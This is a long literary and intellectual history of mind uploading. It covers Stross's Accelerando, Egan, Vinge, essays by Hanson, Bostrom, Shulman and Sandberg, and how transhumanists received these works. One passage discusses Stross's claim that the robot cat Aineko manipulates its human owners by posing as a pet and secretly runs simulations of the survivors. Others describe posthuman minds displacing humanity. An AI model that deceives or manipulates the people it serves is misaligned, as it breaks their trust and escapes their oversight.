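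An example with invented numbers shows the limits of copying an uploaded mind. Suppose a deal has 40 clauses, each with two options, and the clauses affect one another, so a human negotiator has to consider every combination. There are 2^40 of these, or about 1.1 trillion. At one per second, a single upload would need almost 35,000 years, while a million copies could finish in under 13 days. With 50 clauses, the same million copies would need almost 36 years, and finishing in 13 days would take about a billion copies. If a rebuilt mind can somehow grasp all the clauses at once, it can add ten more whenever it likes, and each time the human will need about a thousand times as much computing.

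The rebuilt minds suffer a different harm. According to Sirhan, the additions that let people take full advantage of Economics 2.0 break their "narrative chain of consciousness", leaving a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. He calls the result efficient and flexible, but says it isn't a conscious human being in any recognisable sense. That could mean that it is conscious but no longer human, or that it isn't conscious. The LessWrong post points out that Stross never settles whether the Vile Offspring have experiences. If they don't, nobody benefits from the wealth their economy produces.

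Marszalski compares this with Bostrom's fear that future evolution may leave no room for minds of a human kind, and calls joining the new economy suicidal from a human point of view. That choice can affect everyone even if most people don't make it. Suppose rebuilt traders start with a millionth as much wealth as everybody else, and that their wealth grows by 2% per trading day while everyone else's grows by 1%. After about 1,400 trading days the two groups will be equally rich, and after another 1,400 the rebuilt traders will own all but a millionth of the total, even though they steal nothing and everyone else gets richer every trading day. If their market fits a trading day into one second, this will take about 47 minutes.

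Stross's humans get richer. On Saturn, food, housing, clothes and monster trucks are free, and the guide describes the colony as wealthier than any society its readers have heard of, yet a "poverty-stricken backwater" beside its neighbours. Gianni's hopes have more or less come true there. Marszalski goes further, saying that energy and computing power are no longer scarce once most matter can compute. That is true for human needs, but the Vile Offspring want to use all the matter there is. They are about to take Earth apart just to fill a gap in the shells of computers around the Sun, which already block so much light that Earth's plants are starving.

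Uploads are in the same position as everyone else here. They use much less matter than people with bodies, but the Vile Offspring could use that matter too. As Moravec noted, an upload also uses storage to simulate its body, and any mind that tracks its computing resources will notice that the uploads it hosts do this. By the 2080s, one gram of the new computers can simulate in a few minutes every life a given person might have led, so human thought is hardly scarce either.

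The Vile Offspring can also do harm without hating anyone. MacLeod's fast uploads enslaved people and attacked their computers, but the bulletins describe the latest posthumans as less hostile than earlier ones and much more alien. The bulletins compare humans watching the inner planets disappear to tapeworms trying to follow their host's conversation.

Uploads can run away more easily than people with bodies. The *Field Circus* carried dozens of uploaded people in a computer the size of a drink can. Moving them in their bodies would have taken more energy than the new states around Jupiter could spare. But uploads still need somewhere to go and someone to provide the transport, and the people at Saturn do not agree that they need to leave.

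### People nobody asked for

The colonists are also trying to look after a flood of new arrivals called the resimulated, whom the Vile Offspring make and then discard. They are reconstructions of historical people, apparently based on the writings those people left and the genes of their relatives. Each wakes on Saturn with a new body, suspicious memory gaps and a false memory of having died. In the guide, they learn that "this is the first time you have ever been alive". Its explanations of why they were made are only guesses, and include historical research, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery.

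The Vile Offspring have far less to work from than the jewel in Egan's "Learning to Be Me", because a person's books leave out nearly everything that person thought. The courts on Saturn reasonably hold that the resimulated have no right to the identity they remember. They may use the original's name if the original is confirmed dead, but can't claim the property. They are still free individuals, and anyone who deliberately takes away their ability to consent, or stops them from running, commits a crime.

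An enemy could exploit this generous law. Stross has described the resimulated as an attack on the survivors, like overloading a website with requests until it fails. Every arrival needs a home, an education and somebody to explain what has happened. Newcomers can also become citizens in about four hours, so the Vile Offspring could send Saturn any number of voters, much as a rich Copy might duplicate himself before an election. These voters would be sincere and unaware that they had been sent for a purpose. Stross doesn't state this plan in the bulletins, but the colonists couldn't rule it out.

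Amber's family forms a party to contest an election, proposing to leave the Solar System before the Vile Offspring reach Saturn, and loses to the people who would rather stay. The family still gets many people away because the lobsters, who have prospered under Franklin's contract, agree to help in return for a version of Manfred joining one of their expeditions. Manfred had argued, with the law in mind, that how people treated the lobsters would matter to humans later. The law gives the refugees no help, and they escape because the lobsters have survived and are willing to make a deal.

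Stross explains that the Vile Offspring don't come after the humans because minds that think this fast can't bear to be far from the centre. By the time a probe reached another star, their whole economy would have changed beyond recognition. The LessWrong post calls this hard to believe, since a single exception would threaten every human hiding place. One commenter adds that even very impatient traders could profit from a distant star by selling a claim on it to slightly more patient ones, who could do the same in turn. Stross's humans are safe only if none of the Vile Offspring, who are highly skilled at finance, think of this.

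### The cat

Readers have often responded cheerfully to the novel. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) describes it as the story of humanity's "transcendence", and Crooked Timber called Economics 2.0 Stross's "most hilarious idea". The LessWrong post has "reasonably nice" in its title, although its author thinks real humans would be less likely to survive.

The bulletins in the Accelerando stories begin with "Welcome" and report that someone has caught raccoons programming microwave ovens. The guide to Saturn includes a request that anyone who suspects they are a fictional character contact the city immediately. But the stories also mention, in the same breezy tone, that India and Pakistan have held their "long-awaited nuclear war", then move on to the next item.

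Stross, who has since dismissed belief in the Singularity as a new form of Christianity, objects to the cheerful reading. In a reply to the LessWrong post, he wrote that the Wunch and the Vile Offspring outcompete humans and leave most of them dead by the eighth story. In May 2026, posting on Hacker News as cstross, he told readers never to let anyone call the book techno-optimistic. He said that by the end the entire species is extinct, except as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive".

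The stories support much of this. Early in "Elector" there are at least six billion people. Most of those with bodies live on Earth, and Saturn has room for a few million. By "Survivor" Earth is gone. If only five million people escaped, fewer than one in a thousand survived. Stross never describes the deaths of the rest, so a reader following the Macx family's adventures can easily miss them.

Stross also claims that the people in the final bulletin are simulations, which the family's robot cat, Aineko, is running for its own reasons. This claim is harder to check. The bulletin describes humans who now live among the brown dwarfs and whom their grandparents would mostly recognise, and nothing in it reveals a simulation. Stross also says that Aineko narrates the book, though the early stories describe the cat from outside, like any other character. But a narrator who was running the survivors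 could describe them in exactly the same words, so the bulletin can't disprove his claim.

Aineko starts out as a Sony toy. Manfred improves its mind in his spare time, and Pamela, who is interested in the anatomy of cats' brains, adds some feline instincts. In "Lobsters", Manfred worries that the stolen brain map of a dead kitten might be inside Aineko's plastic skull, and in "Troubadour" Aineko dreams of "laser-guided mice". Aineko has outlived almost everyone, so if uploaded kittens did go into it, one of the creatures that nobody in the bar tried to save has survived.

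When Manfred is upset, the cat hides and mews, and he usually stops to comfort it. When he has nightmares about Pamela, the cat knows he is in pain but doesn't care, as long as the power stays on. His software agents borrow processors from the cat, so some of his thoughts run inside it. In the same story he senses that "a subtle intrusion" drove him and Pamela apart, then tells himself it is too early for anyone to be hacking minds like his.

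In Stross's account, Aineko has worked out that humans are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. This reverses Ellen's remark in *The Cassini Division* about the power babies have over adults, because here the stronger mind plays the baby. The humans feed it, confide in it and carry it from one home to the next. They cannot easily tell what it wants, because it would behave like an affectionate cat whether it loved them or was using them.

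In "Survivor", Aineko approaches Manni, who has never met a talking cat and screams for his mother. Aineko tells him there is no need to panic and it won't hurt him, and he calms down enough to ask who it is. If Stross is right about the ending, Manni is a program that Aineko is running.

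## The same dangers in essays by Hanson, Bostrom and others

While novelists were writing about uploads, a few analysts wrote essays about the same dangers. They seem to have drawn most of their arguments from economics and evolutionary theory rather than from novels. But members of both groups had read Moravec, and Vinge commented on a draft of the earliest essay.

### Who had read what

Robin Hanson dated *If Uploads Come First* 8 March 1994, the year Egan's *Permutation City* came out. He doesn't mention Egan. The only fiction he cites is Platt's *The Silicon Man*, in a footnote about taking a brain apart and modelling it, which also cites a technical report by Ralph Merkle. He says many of the discussions behind the essay took place on the extropians' mailing list, and he thanks Moravec, More and Vinge for their comments. Vinge had therefore read about mass-produced upload workers nine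 years before he published "The Cookie Monster", so any influence between the two works ran from the essay to the story.

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) cites Hanson's essay when he suggests that some future minds might value reproduction above everything else. He also considers the objection that questions about superintelligent minds are pure speculation and belong to science-fiction writers, and calls this "quite the wrong attitude". His references include no novels.

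In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom refers readers to Hanson for the economics of uploading. The only novel he cites is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in a note about societies that have stopped changing. Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001, a month before Stross's first *Accelerando* story and more than two years before "Curator", the story about an economy with no use for humans. He revised the paper later, so the draft may not have contained every step of the argument, but he was working on the subject before Stross's version reached print.

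Missing citations are weak evidence that Hanson and Egan didn't simply borrow from each other, because Egan had forgotten reading Dennett's story about a spare mind, and an academic might leave out a novel for fear of looking unserious. Their conclusions are better evidence, because Hanson's uploads take nearly every job and Egan's can't get one.

Moravec is a more likely common source. In May 2000 Hanson told the extropians that he especially liked one part of Moravec's article "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction", which Yudkowsky had cited. In that part Moravec argues that even immortals would have to change in directions they hadn't chosen, because their competitors would keep improving.

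### The lawyer who will work for less

Hanson's argument concerns an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether there are more people like her:

1. An investor offers to lend the money for a copy. The lawyer will keep her home, her spouse and her job, and the copy will start with nothing.
2. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough, after repaying the loan, to have a life worth living.
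3. The copy needs no childhood and no law school, so it starts work at once.
4. If wages are still high enough, she makes another copy, and her copies can do the same.
5. The copying stops when wages have fallen to the lowest amount that she would accept for a copy.

Most uploads might refuse such offers, but that matters little if a few accept. Suppose a country has 100,000 contract lawyers who earn $100,000 each, and that wages halve whenever the number of lawyers doubles. An upload's computer and loan cost $10,000 a year. Living lawyers won't work for less than $40,000 and most uploads won't work for less than $30,000, but one upload will accept $12,000.

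| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | Everyone is willing to work |
| 250,000 | $40,000 | Living lawyers start to leave |
| 333,000 | $30,000 | Most uploads start to leave |
| 833,000 | $12,000 | Every lawyer is a copy of the same person |

If her copies doubled every month, she could fill the whole profession in less than twenty months. Wages would then stay at $12,000 only until investors found somebody willing to work for $11,000.

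Hanson expected investors to look for such people, which would change uploads' values as well as their earnings. Each round of copying would favour capable people who think life is worth living even when it is hard, and who spend little on anything that doesn't make them more productive. They would rarely have children, because a child is a poor investment when one can copy a trained adult. They would see deletion as something like forgetting a party because they had drunk too much. Hanson noted that someone could speed up this selection by trying drugs or torture on a mind, restarting it from the same point each time until something worked. He didn't recommend this, and he suspected that people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

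Hanson was nevertheless fairly cheerful about the result. In the example, clients pay the same $10 billion a year as before and get more than eight times as much legal work. Displaced lawyers could gain overall if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads, though a lawyer whose only asset was a law degree would lose nearly everything. Hanson advised his readers to spread their investments. He advised politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying. He admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

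He also advised against treating uploads as property or banishing them to space. He argued that short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Segregated groups and slaves have rebelled much more often.

*Permutation City* is the closest story to Hanson's argument. Egan's Copies cost too much to hire, and Hanson describes a process that would start once they were cheap, even if nobody intended harm.

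Hanson lets the original decide whether the copy's life will be worth living. In Egan's *Permutation City*, Paul Durham makes that decision five times, and each Copy wants to shut itself down as soon as it wakes. Hanson did expect early uploads to go mad or attempt suicide, but he blamed bad brain models and a lack of contact with the world. The Copy in the novel's opening chapter has an excellent brain model and is still horrified to be the Copy. Hanson could reply that investors would soon stop lending to people like Durham, but they would learn whom to avoid only by waking a copy of each candidate and seeing how it felt.

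### Competition without anybody in it

Bostrom extends Hanson's argument about the selection of values and asks whether the winners would have minds at all. In the first of his two scenarios, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different people. An upload can then rent arithmetic or language skills from specialists, and eventually hire a module to make its personal decisions. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking become like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose ground to those who don't. The result might be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

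In his second scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because jokes, friendship and music no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom doubts that display would preserve any of these things for long. A peacock's extravagant tail shows a peahen that he is fit enough to survive despite it, and perhaps a sense of humour does the same for people. But uploads can reproduce without mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more that way than from its jokes.

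The first scenario depends on whether modules work well separately. If a mathematics module had to fit one particular language module, and both had to fit the part that makes decisions, the most efficient unit might still be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom sees no good reason to count on this. He argues only that nobody has grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value, not that either scenario is likely.

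Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds, but a single country couldn't do this safely. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and the one with the tax grows by 2.5% a year while the other grows by 3%. After 1,000 years the first would own less than 1% of their combined wealth, and if the economies of fast uploads grew a thousand times faster, this would take one year. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He concedes that it might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

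In *Accelerando*, Economics 2.0 breaks up the minds of people who join it in much the way Bostrom feared. Stross offers no remedy except escape, so Bostrom's proposals for a tax and a singleton add something the novel lacks. But Bostrom doesn't discuss the politics of getting either one. The colonists at Saturn can see the inner planets disappearing, and they still vote against the party that wants to leave. A government that waited until the danger was obvious might find that most of its voters were too comfortable to support action.

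In a note, Bostrom suggests a protection against value drift that none of the novels tries. Before modifying your mind, you would make a copy of yourself and give it the authority to reverse the change if it disapproved. Inoshiro in *Diaspora* would have needed to make the copy before the gamma-ray burst, because a later copy would share Inoshiro's grief and probably approve of the permanent outlook.

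### Loyal copies

Hanson and Bostrom mostly imagine copies as rivals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what happens if copies cooperate. He cites Hanson and Bostrom but no fiction. In January 2010 he had given an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, that compared groups of cooperating copies to social insects.

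Shulman's superorganism is a group of related uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Some members might not regard deletion as death if a similar enough copy carried on. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards thinking the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards thinking the traveller dies. Other members might think of themselves as soldiers and accept death for a cause.

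Such a group could save a worker at her most alert, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. It could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. At the low wages Hanson describes, even a small advantage would be decisive. If a computer costs $10,000 a year and an ordinary upload earns exactly that, a loyal one who earns $11,000 can offer $10,500 for the machine, and the ordinary upload can no longer afford the computer it needs to exist.

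Shulman's most original idea is to use loyal copies as police. A government would test one saved mind exhaustively, copy it to make as many officers as the government wanted, and replace each officer with a fresh copy before experience could change its values. There could be as many officers as other residents. Shulman acknowledges that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

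Two countries that distrusted each other could even form joint inspection teams. Each would contribute its own loyal copies, let them send only short, public messages, and regularly return them to their saved states so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. But the same loyalty would make war more tempting. A surprise attack that destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of the attacker's own people would appall ordinary individuals, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and make replacements.

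In Vinge's "The Cookie Monster", Gerry Reich already resets his staff to their first day again and again. Shulman adds consent and a way to check a worker's loyalty before copying her. Vinge's story also shows a weakness that Shulman doesn't discuss. Because Dixie Mae always starts from the same file, Rob and Danny can learn which insult will bring her to their door, and it will work again the next time. In the same way, a million identical officers would all fall for the same trick, and resetting them would stop them from learning to recognise it, while the person using the trick could keep a record of what worked.

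In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Hanson replied that families and firms share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that agreement gets harder to maintain as a group grows. A superorganism that allowed only brief copies of one central mind would also innovate less. Copies learn different things in different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of a superorganism's benefits. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running.

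This answer works well for lawyers and accountants, whose contracts somebody else can enforce, but less well for the police, who do the enforcing. Hanson's substitute for loyalty also relies on the kind of advance consent that Durham's Copies repudiated.

### What an upload is owed

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) discusses what people might do to uploads, rather than what uploads might do. He already knew the fiction. In 1997 he had called *Permutation City* *the* book about uploading.

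Sandberg argues that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. A scientist who would anaesthetise a living mouse before surgery would then have a reason to do the equivalent for an emulated one. The uploaded kittens in *Accelerando* can't ask for citizenship, but the principle would cover them too.

Stross's "Lobsters" suggests two limits to this protection. Uploads treated like real animals get no more protection than those animals do, and people boil lobsters. People also have to follow the principles, and someone who badly needs money, like the owner of the kittens in the story, may not.

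In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether a human upload would have a right to run in real time, so that it could take part in society. The poorest Copies in *Permutation City* would benefit most from such a right. But somebody would have to pay for it, and Bostrom had warned that a guaranteed income for uploads would quickly bankrupt any government that also let them copy themselves without limit. So a right to run in real time would probably require a limit on copying.

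The report also mentions pirated copies, instant erasure and disputes over who owns a brain scan. Hanson had raised piracy twenty years earlier. He thought that thieves who stole one copy of an upload might turn it into millions of slaves, and that sensible uploads might want skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered whether researchers should develop emulation in the open, and tentatively favoured openness. They concluded that it would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if computers are bound to be insecure. The philosopher Chomanski later took up Sandberg's work and looked for institutions that could protect emulated people and animals, whose situation makes them unusually vulnerable.

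### *The Age of Em* and the present

Hanson expanded his 1994 argument into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. He still expected low wages and vast numbers of copies of a few people. He also described workers who split off a copy for a few hours' work, after which the copy ends or retires to a slower, cheaper life. Running slowly, which is a sign of poverty in *Permutation City*, is a form of retirement in Hanson's book.

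The 1994 essay assumes that designing an AI from scratch is harder than modelling a brain, and AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. The wage argument doesn't need brains, however, because it applies to any capable worker that somebody can copy cheaply. Hanson himself recommended the same investments in case AI arrived first. (On which should come first, Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Shulman, argued that emulation would not be a stable resting point but might help people build safe AI.)

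Emulating a human brain is still a distant goal. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about two million times as many connections.

Some people are already making plans that depend on surviving as an emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them, whether an emulation could count as genuine revival. One respondent answered that "Identity is as identity does" and that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. That is true, but it means the emulation's enthusiasm can't show that the person has survived, just as the jewel in "Learning to Be Me" would say the same things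 whether or not its owner had survived.

The survey also discusses branching. It cites the view that a person consists mainly of memories, so making and deleting copies may be acceptable as long as the memories last. Even by that standard, Reich wrongs Dixie Mae every time he resets her, because he erases her memories.

The discussion then raises the danger depicted in *The Silicon Man*, that whoever controls the computer may not have the upload's interests at heart, though it cites a 2020 article for this rather than Platt. It adds that the danger may be more worrying for people who believe the upload would really be them. They would expect to wake up in that computer themselves, rather than pity a stranger who did.

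## What transhumanist readers took from the stories

The extropians' reading lists and arguments clearly show that transhumanists read these stories, and there is good evidence that they took words and examples from them. It is much harder to establish whether the stories changed anyone's beliefs about uploading, because people who already like the idea are the most likely to read them. One of the best records of how readers used the fiction is a March 1999 conversation in which extropians considered several fictional futures as places to live.

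### Where would you want to live?

On 17 March Yudkowsky asked the extropians' list where they, personally, would want to live. He named three fictional worlds that he expected to be the favourites, and said that people could also invent their own:

- Permutation City, the uploads' city in Egan's novel, where computing power never runs short
- The Culture, from the novels of Iain M. Banks, a rich interstellar society of humans and machines in which superintelligent AIs called Minds solve the hard problems
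- The High Beyond, from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which the galaxy has zones that limit how clever anything can become. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where AI is impossible. The High Beyond borders on the Transcend, the home of superintelligent beings called Powers.

Subscribers varied in how well they knew these fictional futures. Scott Badger didn't recognise the three that Yudkowsky thought most popular and asked what they were. Sandberg described all three and several more, including the world of Platt's *Protektor*, where computers look after people so well that attempts to leave usually fail.

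Dan Hook and Billy Brown chose the High Beyond because there would be real work to do there. Brown did not want to spend eternity on "hedonic engineering and navel contemplation", and imagined rescuing whole civilisations from the Slow Zone. Sandberg had loved *Diaspora*, but thought its polises, like Permutation City, might be a bit too isolationist to live in. He preferred the Logarchy, from Walter Jon Williams's *Aristoi*, where people earn power by passing examinations, although he saw drawbacks in its politics.

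Yudkowsky chose a world of his own, the Archive. If computing power were unlimited after the Singularity, a person could keep running at many levels of intelligence at once. Millions of versions might alter their minds in strange ways, but the person who first saw the Singularity would always remain as a backup. Unlike the copy in Bostrom's later proposal, this backup would have no authority to reverse the other versions' changes.

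### Fehlinger and the people left behind

James Fehlinger replied on 19 March with a much longer answer, in which he went through the three worlds and rejected each of them.

He disliked the Culture because the Minds have taken over from humans. They are polite to people, but he thought this barely hid their contempt. The Culture pretends that humans and machines govern together, although the Minds have all the power. It also gets its human agents to suffer and risk their lives for rewards that are trivial by its own standards. Most humans there have neither the desire nor the means to catch up with the Minds, and he expected them to slowly die out.

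The High Beyond has a ceiling on intelligence, and anyone who tries to get past it by entering the Transcend may be swallowed by a Power or used for purposes nobody can understand, which he called "a bummer".

One transhumanist reader was put off by the city in Greg Egan's Permutation City because a mad genius and a group of billionaires had founded it. He thought he might feel more at home there if he were Bill Gates. He knew that Peer, a much poorer Copy (an uploaded mind), gets in as a stowaway and eventually has a universe of his own, but the idea of running too slowly to take part in society did not satisfy him. He also noted that ordinary humanity never learns that Elysium exists, and that Egan doesn't say what became of everyone else.

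Fehlinger chose the polises of *Diaspora*. Scans are expensive in *Permutation City*, but in *Diaspora* the nanomachines that turn people into software are free to anyone who asks. No gulf separates former humans from minds that began as software, and anyone willing to spend the time can contribute something. Humans there become superior beings together, whereas in the worlds he found alienating, the Minds, the Powers or a rich elite leave them behind.

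His description of *Diaspora* is kinder than the novel. He compared the remaining fleshers to the Amish and mentioned only briefly that no humans in the flesh are alive after the gamma-ray burst. Everybody is welcome in the polises, but a reader who wanted to keep a human body might well count *Diaspora* as another world that leaves people behind.

Fehlinger and Hook also disagreed about the High Beyond. Hook liked it because its residents have the chance to grow without bound, while Fehlinger disliked it because they don't. Readers who disagree like this are probably judging the novels by hopes they already had. Fehlinger may have learned from Egan to want a future that includes everyone, or he may have already wanted one and found *Diaspora* closest to it. He compared its transformation of humanity to the one in Ray Kurzweil's recent non-fiction book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so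 he had at least one other source for the idea. Yudkowsky had asked an emotional question, so the answers are weak evidence of what people thought would really happen.

### Vinge's words, other people's reasons

Six days later the list was arguing about Fehlinger's worry as a practical problem. A subscriber who signed as den Otter thought that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend. He also proposed leaving Earth before the trouble started, perhaps for Mars. Yudkowsky thought there was "effectively zero" chance that some humans would survive by transcending while the rest died, and added, "We're all in this together." Michael Lorrey expected the first uploads to be expensive and the price to fall as more people used the technology, which would make it impractical for everyone to wait their turn.

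None of these arguments depends on fiction. Lorrey's is about economies of scale, and Yudkowsky argued mainly that anyone whose self survived the process wouldn't kill their fellow humans. But some of Yudkowsky's terms look like Vinge's. In these messages he writes of humans who "Transcend" and of "AI Powers", and he had earlier described his Archive as lying behind a "Zone Barrier".

In June 1999 Yudkowsky repeated an estimate that, at the current rate of progress, a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could upload one person in 2040. He thought the Singularity would then follow easily, because one could simply speed up the upload. He could have got the idea of a fast upload from a novelist or from Moravec, and he defended it as a matter of engineering.

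Other borrowings are easier to trace because the borrowers named their sources. Platt's "infomorph" was already in the extropians' glossary. *Lexicon of Terms*, a repost of an extropian word list, also includes a term for a person whose mental enhancement has a drawback, which Yudkowsky coined in 1996 from Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*. In *what it's like to be uploaded*, Broderick (2000) told the mailing list that anyone proposing a new model of the experience would have to "tussle with the versions Greg has devised".

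The books also reached people who arrived after the extropians' heyday. *Free Hard SF Novels & Short Stories* (XiXiDu, 2010), a reading list for LessWrong, included *Accelerando*, Egan's stories and Yudkowsky's crossover of Vinge's fiction and Egan's. A crossover is a joke for people who know both originals, so Yudkowsky evidently expected some of his readers to know both authors' work.

### Yudkowsky and the table legs

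By 2008 some futurists were wary of fiction. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, quotes a Jim Fehlinger, apparently the same man, complaining that "hard-core futurists" now dismissed all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The blogger took this to mean people like Yudkowsky. Yet that December Yudkowsky built an essay around one of Egan's characters. This use of fiction is consistent with distrusting it as a guide to the future, because a novel can vividly illustrate a mistake without being evidence that anyone will make it.

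In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky described his whole Fun Theory series, about what would make a very long life worth living, as a reply to Egan that listed the ways in which Egan's uploaded civilisations "Fail At Fun". His example was Peer, with his 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky also promised to explain what was wrong with the Culture and how to fix it, so two of the three worlds from his 1999 question had become problems for him to solve.

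Yudkowsky observes that learning is fun but uses up fun. A novice who struggles with a first Rubik's Cube discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves nearly everything else in place. The novice learns less from a second cube, and someone making a 162,329th table leg learns nothing. An immortal who never became cleverer might therefore run out of things worth learning. Yudkowsky's remedy is to become cleverer, because some impossible problems then become merely difficult, which makes them enjoyable.

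An example with invented numbers shows why growth matters. Suppose a mind of ability N can find N² lessons worth learning and learns one a day. (Yudkowsky mentions N² as a ridiculously slow rate of growth.) A mind that stays at 1,000 has a million lessons, enough for about 2,700 years, but Egan's Elysium lasts seven thousand. If the mind doubles its ability before the lessons run out, it will have four million, enough for nearly 11,000 years in total.

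Yudkowsky offered the busy beaver problem as evidence that deep lessons don't run out. The problem is to find the largest number of steps a simple imaginary computer with N internal states can take before it stops. He gives the answers for one to four states as 1, 6, 21 and 107. No single program can compute the answer for every N, so a mind with infinite time would keep meeting new behaviour. He called this suggestive but not conclusive. A commenter asked why solving one more irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than turning one more table leg. Yudkowsky's argument about novelty doesn't resolve this, because a person can learn something new every day and still feel that none of it matters.

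Yudkowsky's lesson about self-editing still holds despite this objection. Peer made his life satisfying by editing himself to enjoy carving table legs. Yudkowsky argued that Peer might as well have edited himself to enjoy noughts and crosses, because this was "not a worthy use of a human-level intelligence". He thought people should edit themselves to take on harder problems, at a pace that lets them absorb what they learn, rather than lower their standards until trivial problems satisfy them.

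In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that a mind shouldn't get bored with its most basic values, such as caring about sentient minds, or with routine processes like breathing, but should look for novelty in nearly everything between. Moravec had expected uploads to begin editing themselves by delaying boredom. For Yudkowsky, that would be a dangerous place to start, because boredom would have made Peer leave the workshop.

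*Permutation City* clearly influenced Yudkowsky's writing by provoking him to disagree with it. He also suspected that fiction like this put people off cryonics, since even science fiction writers seemed unable to imagine a better future. He offered no evidence for that, but if he was right, the movement lost some supporters because of the novels.

### Did Egan inspire the Singularity Institute?

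Around 2010, LessWrong readers argued about whether Egan had influenced the founders of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped set up in 2000 to work on AI smarter than humans. One reader thought *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* had probably been a significant inspiration. Another couldn't see how, having noticed when reading the novels around 2005 that they contained no artificial intelligence.

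Taken literally, that is wrong. Yatima in *Diaspora* grows from a program and was never human, and the Lambertians in *Permutation City* evolve inside a computer. But neither novel has a superhuman AI of the kind that worried the institute, one so far ahead of people that they couldn't understand or resist it. A defender of Egan's influence conceded that the ideas about AI and the Singularity had come from Vinge, but thought Egan had made the institute's goal, a world of uploads, seem livable by treating it as an ordinary place where life goes on.

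Another participant cited more direct evidence from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute published on how to design a benevolent AI. According to this participant, Yudkowsky wrote there that a passage from *Diaspora* had affected his entire train of thought about the Singularity. Someone else pointed out that he had quoted the passage as an example of what should not happen.

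This is the best evidence that any of the stories changed a transhumanist's mind, because it comes from him directly and dates from within four years of the novel's publication. He had also called *Permutation City* required reading in 1997, well before the institute existed. But the evidence covers only one founder and his view of how the Singularity might go wrong. It doesn't suggest that Egan persuaded him that uploading would work.

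Other readers' memories are mixed. One LessWrong member first met transhumanist ideas in *Permutation City* and was later disappointed by Egan's own views on AI. Another, on first reading the novels, found it natural that a mind could run on something other than a brain, and only later began to doubt how much uploading would achieve. Such memories are unreliable, and the sample is biased because someone who read *Diaspora* and lost interest in the subject would not have been on LessWrong to say so.

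### What the surveys measured

Surveys of ordinary people avoid some of that bias. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, asked 952 people in four samples to read a short story in which a scientist uploads himself by gradual replacement. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion" from 1 to 7, and used the same scale for twelve statements about their interest in science fiction.

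In every sample, people who liked science fiction more also approved of the scientist more. The coefficients below come from models that also controlled for moral concerns about purity and, in some samples, factors such as religiosity and disgust.

| Sample | People | Extra approval for each extra point of interest in science fiction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 268 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
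| Visitors to a Finnish library | 160 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.38 |
| Visitors to the same library, second study | 221 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| Finnish students | 303 | 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.33 |

A keen fan who scored 7 would therefore approve between 0.6 and 1.7 points more than a non-fan who scored 1, a real but not enormous difference. In the second library study, adding interest in science fiction to a model with only age and sex raised the share of the variation it explained from 12% to 20%.

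In these studies, Laakasuo and colleagues experimentally varied whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and whether his heart stopped. Neither made a significant difference. They didn't randomly assign anyone to read science fiction, but they still concluded that familiarity with transhumanist themes seemed to play a significant role in determining people's attitudes. A LessWrong post, *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, repeated this conclusion. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) claimed more firmly that exposure to science fiction "increases acceptance".

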